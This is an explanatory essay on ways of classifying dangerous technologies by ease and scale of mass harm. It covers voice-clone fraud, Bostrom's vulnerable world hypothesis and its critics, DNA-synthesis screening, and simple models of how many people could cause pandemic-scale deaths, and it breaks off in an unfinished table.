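# Typologies of technological vulnerability by ease and scale of mass harm

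## What is being sorted, and why

Typologies of technological vulnerability are ways of sorting dangerous technologies. Most sort them by how easily people can use them to cause mass harm and how large that harm is. Some also consider how fast the harm arrives, or the last point at which anyone can stop it. Philosophers, researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss), strategists, disaster researchers, government planners and AI regulators have all built such typologies. They are meant to help decide which dangers people can guard against for themselves, and which call for a state or a few companies to restrict the means of harm.

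AI could make both phone scams and pandemics worse. A criminal could copy someone's voice from a short recording, phone a relative, claim an emergency and ask for money. A small group could release an engineered virus that spreads around the world. Precautions by individuals look roughly adequate against the scam but doubtful against the virus.

### A cloned voice and a released virus

Cloning a voice takes little money and few recordings. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers from two recordings each, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. When listeners heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker back to back, they judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group of 300 judged whether single clips were real or artificial, and identified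 the clones 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not improve their judgments.

People can't reliably detect a faked voice by ear, so the useful precaution is a procedure. The FBI, in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), advises families to agree on a secret word, and anyone who gets a suspicious call to hang up, look up the number independently and ring back. The agency gives no figure for how often this works. SecureWorld (2026), in *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, warns companies that calling back a known number is no longer a reliable check. Victims reported 22,364 AI-related frauds to the FBI in 2025, with losses of $893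 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Calls that faked a relative in distress accounted for a little over $5 million of those losses. These are minimum figures, because victims can only report the AI they noticed. "Adequate" here means that losses stay bounded and ordinary life continues, which is a fairly low standard.

The scam works only if its target decides to send money, and a family rule can prevent that whatever the neighbors do. If the rule fails, one family loses money. A contagious virus can spread without any such decision. A household can stay indoors or wear masks, but its risk still depends on how many other people are infected, and one successful release can eventually reach people who took every precaution. Vaccines help once somebody has developed, made and distributed them. *Small models, big threats* (2026) raises the possibility that designing and deploying a bioweapon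 with AI will be much easier than getting a vaccine to a population, even if public institutions have far more computing power than the attackers.

Incentives also differ. A family that agrees on a secret word keeps the whole benefit, whereas a family that isolates a sick member mostly protects strangers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, note that parties tend to invest too little in protection when its benefits are diffuse. Scattered precautions may still work against a pandemic, but their success depends on how many people take them and how soon, while a family's precaution against the phone call works mostly regardless of what others do.

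### Ease and scale

Ease depends on what a person needs to cause the harm: skill, money, time, materials and collaborators. Sometimes one of these can substitute for another. In January 2024, as Barrington and colleagues recount, a political consultant paid a magician $150 for a clone of President Biden's voice, and a telecommunications company carried the message to an estimated tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire. The consultant needed no technical skill of his own. In other cases, a shortage of one ingredient prevents the harm, however plentiful the rest. Someone who gets biological knowledge from an AI model, for example, still needs a laboratory to make anything with it. A tool therefore makes a harmful task much easier only if it removes the shortage that was holding the person back.

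Scale covers deaths, economic loss and reversibility. A bank can sometimes return stolen money, and a city can rebuild, but extinction is irreversible. It also matters whether scale is measured for one incident or for all the incidents in a year, because each voice scam does little harm but the losses add up.

Neither ease nor scale is enough on its own to rank dangers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this by holding ease fixed. Five semi-skilled people work for a year and produce either a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons or a biological agent that kills billions from one release. Bostrom thinks most cities could well escape destruction in the nuclear case. In the biological case, he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are.

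Judging a technology by the harm from a single incident misleads in the opposite direction. If an average person could build a hydrogen bomb large enough to destroy a metropolis, one bomber could still hardly devastate civilization, since that would mean building hundreds of bombs and moving them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. On his account, moderate harm that is extremely easy to cause can be as grave as extreme harm that is moderately easy to cause.

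Voice cloning is easier than any of these, so a ranking by ease alone would put it first. But losses from all the cybercrime that victims reported to the FBI in 2025, with or without AI, came to $20.9 billion across more than a million complaints, which is serious but far from a threat to civilization.

### Distributed hardening and central control

Distributed hardening is protection that people, firms and local bodies adopt for themselves, without a central authority restricting the dangerous technology. The family's secret word is an almost pure example. Under central control, a state, a group of states or a few companies restrict a dangerous capability or access to it. The most extreme form is real-time surveillance of the entire world, which is Bostrom's remedy for a discovery that would let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials.

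Most proposals combine restricting access with strengthening society's defenses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an AI developer's safety plan, includes both limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and using AI to harden society's defenses. Advocates of defensive accelerationism, who want to speed up protective technologies, lean toward distributed defenses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on AI models whose parameters anyone can download, endorses building up society's defenses but says this must reinforce governance of the models and never replace it. It is hard to say how far society can rely on such defenses, since Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well they work against AI-related threats.

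DNA-synthesis screening falls between distributed hardening and access restriction. Laboratories order custom genetic material from commercial providers. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the provider compares each ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Screening resembles distributed hardening in that many of the major companies do it voluntarily. But it restricts access to a dangerous capability, and a single lax supplier can defeat the effort for everyone.

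The same procedure moves toward central control as governments begin to require it:

- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed a US Senate bill that would set federal standards, and pointed out that many leading American firms already apply them.
- US policy now covers federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and it would take an act of Congress to reach other buyers.
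- About 34% of the world's providers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, so American rules leave a large gap. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions on access to the US market may spread screening abroad without a treaty.
- Bostrom would go further and have a small number of closely monitored providers do all DNA synthesis, so that nobody could simply buy a machine.

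A software update that a vendor pushes to its customers is also an intermediate case, for a different reason. One company writes the fix and sends it to millions of devices, whose owners only have to leave automatic updates on. The update makes the devices harder to attack but doesn't take attack tools away from anyone.

The range from distributed to central thus conflates how many parties must act with what they act on. Voluntary screening involves many firms acting on the means of attack, while updates involve one firm acting on the targets. Someone who considers only one of these differences can easily miss another person's point, for instance by citing automatic updates as proof that society can cope without central institutions.

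### What a typology is for

People use these schemes to rank dangers, choose where to intervene, or decide who must act. A scheme that suits one of these purposes may not suit another.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covers both the ranking of risks and responsibility for them, and the experts' comments suggest that the two are hard to separate. One respondent deliberately left out highly probable risks, such as data leaks, reasoning that governance and technical safeguards would probably deal with them soon, so the ranking already depended on a forecast of who would act and how well.

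Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), start instead from how a classification might affect policy. They separate natural from engineered pandemics because different policies may work best against each, even when both spread in the same way and damage the same systems. They acknowledge that their classification by origin identifies policies that would reduce a broad class of risks if carried out, but does not show whether anybody will carry them out, given the temptation to leave the burden to others.

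Three tests apply to every scheme that follows.

1. Can someone classify a threat from observable facts? For voice cloning, researchers can measure the price, the length of recording and how often listeners fall for the result. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a pandemic virus, and the number of people who would want to release one is hidden. Even fraud is only partly visible: victims linked AI to less than 8% of investment-fraud losses in 2025, and the FBI's analysis suggests that many of them had no way to tell.
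2. Would two assessors, working separately, choose the same class? Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish risks that a few people can trigger from risks that take many, with a boundary somewhere around one hundred thousand or one million people. They admit that the line is not crisp. Their defense is that most plausible risks fall far to one side of it, which is reasonable, though it leaves the assessors to argue about the rest.
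3. Does the class change what anyone should do? One category in the expert survey, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", takes in cyberattack, weapons development, persuasion and AI systems that copy themselves. An expert can rate that category as severe and still have no idea what to buy, ban or build. Two-step logins help against account theft and do nothing about a pathogen.

A typology that passes one test may fail others. For example, sorting past disasters by death toll would do well on observation and agreement but would give a health ministry very little it could use.

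### "Vulnerability" and "resilience"

The fields that produced these schemes use the word "vulnerability" differently. For Bostrom, it means a level of technology at which civilization by default suffers devastation. Disaster researchers use it for how badly people or systems suffer when they are exposed to a damaging event. Programmers use it for a mistake in code that an attacker can exploit. Bengio and colleagues use the last two senses within a few pages, writing of society's vulnerability to future shocks and then of the software vulnerabilities that AI agents can find. Below, "civilizational vulnerability" has Bostrom's sense, "vulnerability" alone has the disaster researchers' sense, and "software flaw" means a fault in a program.

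"Resilience" is more confusing because its meanings overlap. Bengio and colleagues include anything that helps a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards, and their table lists DNA-synthesis screening as a way to resist. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the word only for things that keep a severe global catastrophe from ending in extinction, such as isolated communities with years of stored food. They would class screening as prevention, so a government's promise to "invest in resilience" may or may not include screening, depending on which definition it uses.

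From here on, "resilience" has the narrower meaning of keeping a catastrophe from becoming permanent or total. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response stops it from growing to global scale.

### Where the schemes came from

Scholars of war compared the ease of attack with the ease of defense to explain when states feel secure and when they are tempted to strike first. Economists worked out how separate defenses combine while studying goods, such as flood barriers, that many people must supply together. Disaster researchers separated hazard, exposure and vulnerability because similar earthquakes kill very different numbers of people in different places. Military and emergency planners became interested in warning time because they need to know how long they have to act. Governments drew up national risk registers to decide which emergencies to prepare for. Legislators and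 AI companies set harm thresholds to decide when a model's capabilities bring extra duties or safeguards. Estimates of how many people could cause a given death toll grew out of research on terrorism and existential risk. Existential-risk research also produced the layers of prevention, response and resilience, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set out in 2020. Bostrom published his four types in 2019, starting from a thought experiment in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery.

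## Bostrom's four types of technological vulnerability

In that thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard thinks of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, as he really did, and then realizes how easily anyone could set one off. He wants to keep this secret, but few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret. A government that believed him could close every physics department, but the dismissed students would speculate about the reason, and some would guess it. The government could also confiscate glass and batteries, though not metal. The optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, frequent police raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

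Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom attributes this difficulty to luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

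### The hypothesis and its conditions

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

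1. Limited preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
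3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom sets this threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know what would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and government. He expects that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

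The hypothesis could be true without civilization being doomed, because of its "unless" clause. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### The four types

A Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes") exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, makes devastation extremely likely. So many people can use the technology that someone will, even if almost everyone else leaves it alone.

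In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which only large states can build nuclear weapons, but missile submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Neither superpower could count on retaliating, so whichever struck first would suffer relatively little damage, and mutual fear could push either into all-out war. In the real Cold War, both sides had a reasonably secure ability to strike back by the mid-1960s, helped a good deal by submarines thought to be untrackable.

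In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. In Bostrom's example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so activities such as driving and logging together cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3.

In a Type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets"), a technology carries a hidden risk that makes accidental devastation the default result of discovering it. For example, a physics experiment might set off a reaction that converts the whole planet into "strange matter". Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the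 two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. An earlier calculation had concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation instead.

Type-1 vulnerabilities depend on people with very unusual motives, while both kinds of Type-2 arise from ordinary motives. The ability of a handful of states to launch a nuclear first strike would be less alarming if only one in a million actors with that ability would choose to use it. Type-0 vulnerabilities can cause harm without anyone intending it.

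The line between Type-0 and Type-2a is hard to apply because it depends on what rivals would have done had they been able to cooperate, which nobody can observe. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases in which the key actors would proceed even if they were well coordinated. Suppose the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. Its leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would. Bostrom would call this Type-2a. He also puts a race to build machine superintelligence under Type-2a, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

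### How ease trades against destructiveness

Bostrom's trade-off between ease and harm falls within Type-1. Total harm is roughly the number of successful incidents multiplied by the harm from each, so the number of incidents needed for devastation is 1.2 billion divided by the deaths per incident.

In Bostrom's two "moderately easy" cases, five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a small nuclear device or a pathogen. If each bomb killed 50,000 people, a figure assumed only for the arithmetic, killing 1.2 billion would take 24,000 bombs, or 120,000 people working undetected for a year. Five people could kill as many with the pathogen, so the nuclear task, though equally easy, would have to succeed 24,000 times as often. The world economy might well collapse long before the 24,000th bomb, which would meet the other half of the definition, and Bostrom says only that the nuclear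 case "might not quite" amount to a civilizational vulnerability.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and can't be deterred. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. If each could destroy a city alone, as in "easy nukes", civilization could not survive, even if none of them knew the others existed. If destroying a city took five people, they could form at most 1,600 teams, and only if they all found each other. If each team's bomb killed 50,000 people, the total would be 80 million deaths, a fifteenth of the threshold. With the pathogen, a single team could reach the threshold.

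The one-in-a-million figure is a guess at the share of people willing to do such things. It doesn't account for how many are also able to, which needs a separate count.

### Why halving the residual helps so little

Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would more plausibly cut Type-1 risk by 5 or 10% than by half. He gives the assumption behind this estimate but not the arithmetic, which readers can reconstruct.

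Let R be the size of the residual, and K the number of its members that it would take to devastate civilization with some new technology. Devastation follows if K is no larger than R. Nobody knows K in advance, so Bostrom spreads the probability about evenly over orders of magnitude: K is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Given that a Type-1 vulnerability has arisen, K lies somewhere between 1 and R. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if K falls between R/2 and R, so the share of risk removed is

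log 2 / log R

With R at 8,000, the cut is 0.30 / 3.90, or 7.7%. If K could range over three orders of magnitude, the cut would be 10%, and over six it would be 5%, which matches Bostrom's figures.

Bostrom also gives a more concrete version, in which he supposes that a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people and treats each level of destructiveness listed below as roughly equally likely. Dividing the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths by the number each person kills gives the number of people needed, if each acts once and no victims overlap.

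| Deaths one person can cause | People needed to kill 1.2 billion |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone alive | 1 |

Halving the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 still leaves more than enough people for every row in the table. The residual would have to shrink by over 85% to rule out even the mildest technology, and by a further factor of ten to rule out the next one.

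This arithmetic covers whether devastation ever happens but ignores the timing. If one person is enough, and each member of the residual has a small chance of acting each year, halving their number roughly doubles the average wait. Bostrom notes that a delay of even a month could matter if a technology is dangerous only until defenses are ready. So changing people's motives may be worth much more than 7.7% when a defense is coming. It may also help early on, when a new technology is so difficult that only specialists in a particular type of laboratory can use it, because those laboratories can screen whom they hire.

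### Stabilizing a vulnerability and closing it

Bostrom prefers differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, to stopping technological development altogether. A complete halt would mean stopping inventive activity nearly everywhere, and he counts the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. He would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which could make bomb material cheaper to produce, and promote better air filters and monitoring of disease outbreaks. This approach can work even if every possible technology eventually gets invented, because their order still matters. But if destruction permanently keeps the advantage over protection, the approach can only delay the danger on its own.

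For a general solution, he turns to policing and governance.

| Type | What could stabilize it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1 | Preventive policing in every country | A single state that refuses leaves a gap, so global governance may have to compel it |
| Type-2a | Global governance, for example disarmament with intrusive inspections | Better surveillance at home may make conflict between states worse |
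| Type-2b | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement | Each state is tempted to let the others bear the cost |
| Type-0 | More caution from whoever gets there first (a partial remedy) | Less cautious people may follow |

Preventive policing here means catching anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment would deter. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody would wear a necklace of cameras and microphones, AI would flag suspicious behavior, and officers would watch the footage and could send a drone or the police. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Controlling pollution doesn't require such surveillance, because emissions take time to accumulate, governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few get away with it.

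The warning before a Type-1 attack could be as short as hours or days, so the surveillance system would have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. Bostrom concedes that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and that someone might use the system to impose totalitarian rule.

All of this would stabilize the world without eliminating the dangerous technology. Bostrom says a vulnerability can also end. In "easy nukes", this happens when technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage, or when people can no longer produce them. Losing the ability to build bombs might not be enough if plenty of finished ones remained. If no protective technology is possible, which he thinks may be the case with nuclear weapons, the world stays permanently vulnerable.

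### Who has to provide the protection?

The four types sort technologies by who does the damage and why, so they don't settle who would pay for a defense. A "reasonably affordable" defense could be a cheap mask that households buy for themselves or a missile shield that only a superpower could build. Type-1 means that there are many potential attackers, but this doesn't determine the number of defenders.

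Voluntary precautions fall short in a Type-1 case by definition. If people and firms would adopt enough protection without being made to, devastation would not be extremely likely, and the technology would not be Type-1. So one has to judge how well voluntary protection would work before applying the label. Anyone who calls a real pathogen "Type-1" and concludes from the label that society needs a panopticon has assumed, without showing it, that voluntary protection would fail.

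This circularity runs through the online debate over Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. Tabarrok argues that mass surveillance isn't necessary because really good vaccines, protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system would deal with a biological black ball. One commenter objected that a black ball devastates civilization by default, so calling something a black ball already assumes that protective equipment won't save us. Tabarrok answered that the case for surveillance is then true by definition. I think both are right, but Tabarrok is describing how a vulnerability might close, while the commenter is describing one that is still open.

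Another commenter noted that some dangerous technologies need to be used only once, in one place, while protection against them has to be everywhere all the time. The same commenter added, however, that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Tabarrok argues that the outcome depends on relative cost. Defenders might counter a virus that costs $5 per infection with a vaccine at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents. That comparison overstates the defender's advantage if the virus is contagious, since the attacker pays only for the first few infections.

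Someone has to pay for protection, even when it is cheap. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that neither Bostrom nor the advocates of defensive accelerationism have worked out how to get markets to supply enough of it. One standard answer from economics is to tax technologies that harm third parties. This requires a government, but one with much more modest powers than the panopticon would need.

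Type-2b shows most clearly that a global problem need not have a central solution. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would be enough to tempt half of humanity. Urging people to abstain is unlikely to work, but they would switch for their own benefit to a harmless substitute that saved them just as much. If clean energy were cheap enough in every use, it could remove the "worse global warming" vulnerability without a treaty. This approach would not work for Type-2a, because a few states decide whether to strike first.

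### Is destruction getting easier?

When Bostrom's paper appeared, many people in the technology industry were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes and computer hacking. In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago.

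Hanson's better evidence comes from Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons are only about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. A cost estimate that Nielsen cites shows why price per unit of destruction can mislead. A modern American hydrogen bomb costs roughly $8,000 per kiloton, but the first bombs required a project costing more than $20 billion in today's money, and a buyer can't pay for just one kiloton's share of that project. A reader of Hanson's post remarked, however, that someone who steals a bomb avoids the development costs.

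The lack of an upward trend in damage by small actors is a good reason to doubt that the world is already moving toward a Type-1 vulnerability. It is much weaker evidence against the vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns what people may discover in the future. In the easy-nukes world, a graph of this damage drawn in 1932 would also have shown no upward trend.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen accepts that a hypothesis compatible with any trend is very hard to test. Even if someone invented a cheap way to wipe out humanity, that would not show that its discovery had been near-inevitable, and no one can explore all possible technologies. He thinks knowledge can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and that it depends largely on whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that are nearly ungovernable.

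Nielsen contrasts the Vulnerable World Hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Other positions fall between the two. He suspects that many technologists hold the friendly view without having argued for it, because it made sense when even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult.

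Nielsen's own example is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium gets hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that consumes everything in its path. The inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they understood the chemistry, and then starting the fire would be trivial. He says he has made only basic checks on the chemistry, so the example is only an illustration.

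Random processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the principles can go straight to the dangerous ones. This answers the common reassurance that any easy way to cause mass harm would already have happened by accident.

Nielsen also came to reject his earlier view that the laws of physics and a civilization's technology settle whether a recipe for ruin exists. Whether a germ can start a pandemic depends partly on what people's immune systems can already fight. Fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire service and building laws. If so, the same invention could be a black ball in one society and a gray one in another, and an assessor has to examine the society as well as the invention. (David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis goes further in this direction, and looks for the danger in the complexity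 of society itself.)

### The surveillance conclusion

Bostrom treats his hypothesis as one reason among others to favor worldwide surveillance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He offers no verdict on the overall balance, and he grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that he thinks mass government surveillance will be necessary to save humanity from its own inventions. He invited this misreading by presenting worldwide surveillance as a plain requirement in the policy summary at the top of his paper and qualifying it only later.

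Hanson finds these caveats inadequate. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considers them well known, but Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits should look equally hard for new drawbacks. He cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" and argues that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely but extreme scenarios that favor more governance against equally extreme ones that favor less. This complaint seems fair, because stronger governance could lead to a permanent global tyranny, which Bostrom himself would count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's partial answer is that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic after an attack.

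Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the reasoning behind the proposal. They distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is only the possibility of future harm, and argue that a state that treats every such possibility as a security matter can justify emergency measures without end. They also ask who gets to define the "humanity" to be protected, and fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks they have misread Bostrom, whose measures grow more drastic only as the threat does. He may be right, but somebody still has to decide how large the threat is, and Hobson and Corry are worried about who would do so.

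Ćirković objects instead that surveillance could create the people it is supposed to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against the human race after being persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution. Creeping totalitarianism might radicalize more people like her, and their number would then seem to justify still more surveillance. A novel is weak evidence for this, though Ćirković also cites scholarship on the death-seeking side of totalitarian movements. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the added risk would be modest, since doubling the residual adds only about as much risk as halving it removes. The residual would have to grow many times over to change the overall risk much.

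Ćirković instead proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn, though an attacker could obviously read the map too. Nielsen compares recipes for ruin to demons in folk tales, which people can summon just by saying their true names. He prefers to ask whether anyone can design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He is somewhat encouraged that past surveillance systems mostly had little outside oversight and no competition, which leaves obvious things to improve, but he has not yet produced a design.

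## Counting the people who could cause a given death toll

How much surveillance is worthwhile depends partly on how many people could cause mass death. Bostrom's figure of one in a million covers only those willing to do so, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual". Other researchers have estimated how many people are able to, and their answers range from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, mostly because they define "able" differently.

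### The curve

For any death toll D, let N(D) be the number of capable actors, meaning people or groups who can carry out every step needed to kill at least D people. N(1) includes nearly every adult. At Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 1.2 billion deaths, N(D) may include only the leaders of the largest nuclear powers. As D increases, N(D) can fall or stay level but never rise, because anyone who can kill at least 10,000 people can also kill at least 1,000.

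Let p be the chance that a capable actor tries and succeeds in a given year. On average, N(D) × p attacks a year then kill at least D people. If each attacker kills as many people as they can, expected deaths per year are p times the area under the N(D) curve.

A single point on the curve can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one technology lets 10,000 people each kill 1,000, another lets ten people each kill a million, and each person's yearly chance of attacking, p, is one in 10,000. Both technologies kill 1,000 people a year on average, but someone who counted only the people able to kill 1,000 would think the first a thousand times worse. The first technology leads to an average of one attack a year, and hospitals and police can learn from each one. The second leads to an average of one attack every thousand years, which gives nobody any practice, but a government could monitor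 all ten people.

New tools can raise the curve by letting more people do what experts already can, or extend it to the right by letting experts cause more deaths. Righetti (2025) deals mostly with the first effect in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, so he suggests reading his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk from future AI. The estimates below all concern biology, and each is one point on the curve.

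### Sotos's two-parameter model

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), the physician John Sotos tries to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. He supposes that E entities (people, groups or states) each control some means of ending civilization, and that a single use is enough to end it. Each entity acts independently and has the same small probability P of using its means in any year.

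Each entity gets through a year without acting with probability 1 − P. The chance that all E of them do so for y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting C(y) to one half and taking logarithms gives the median survival time:

y = ln(1/2) / (E × ln(1 − P))

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, so the formula simplifies to

median survival ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

Only the product matters. Ten times as many capable people are as bad as the same people being ten times as likely to act.

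To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a biomedical literature database, for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 585,000 papers with 1.56 million different author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more papers. He reasoned that if a civilization-ending method emerged from this field, roughly these 180,000 authors would be able to exploit it. With P at one in ten million, E × P is 0.018 and the median survival time is about 39 years.

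This alarming result rests on a count of author names and a guess. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms than publish on genetic techniques. His definition of E is also much stricter than his proxy. It requires the "full stack", from getting the weapon to delivering it on a sufficient scale, and authorship of five papers is weak evidence of that ability. He puts E for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though weapon designs are comparatively well known.

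The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds. P covers accidents and folly as well as malice, but in the model civilization ends whenever somebody triggers the technology. If only one attempt in five worked, the median would rise from 39 years to about 190. The one-in-five figure is based on a database Righetti cites of terrorist attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in which 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological agent got one. Databases like this probably miss many failures, and obtaining an agent is much easier than causing mass death with it, so the true rate for large attacks should be lower. Failed attempts would also alert governments, which the model doesn't account for.

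Sotos was generalizing an earlier model by Cooper (2013), which uses the opposite assumptions. In Cooper's model, everyone is capable of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, and each person has a one in ten million chance of doing so each year. The population starts at ten billion and grows by 2% a year. Extinction, defined as fewer than 4,000 survivors, takes 8,000 years on average.

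Although 8,000 years is far longer than 39, nearly everyone would die almost at once, because ten billion people at Cooper's rate would produce a thousand releases in the first year. The attackers would die too, so releases would become rarer. About 290,000 people would produce one release every 35 years, and growth of 2% a year would make up for each halving by doubling the population in that time. Most of the 8,000 years would therefore pass with fewer people alive than live in a modern city. A typical first release would take Cooper's civilization past Bostrom's threshold of 15% dead.

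### Who counts as capable?

In 2021, the biologist Kevin Esvelt estimated a much smaller number, about 5,000. He started with about two million people with doctorates, kept one in twenty, and then kept one in twenty of those. The estimate assumes that somebody has identified a virus that would cause a pandemic if released. Until then, these people have the skill but no suitable virus, and far fewer people could cause a pandemic on purpose. One publication could therefore raise the count from almost nothing to 5,000 without anybody learning a new technique.

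Both fractions are round numbers. If each were one in ten, the number of capable people would be 20,000, and if each were one in forty, it would be 1,250. With 5,000 capable people and P still at one in ten million, Sotos's formula gives a median of about 1,400 years. The table also gives the times at which the accumulated risk reaches 5% and 1%, and the median if the number of capable people grows by 2% a year.

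| Capable people today | Median | Risk reaches 5% | Risk reaches 1% | Median with 2% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180,000 | 39 years | 3 years | 7 months | 29 years |
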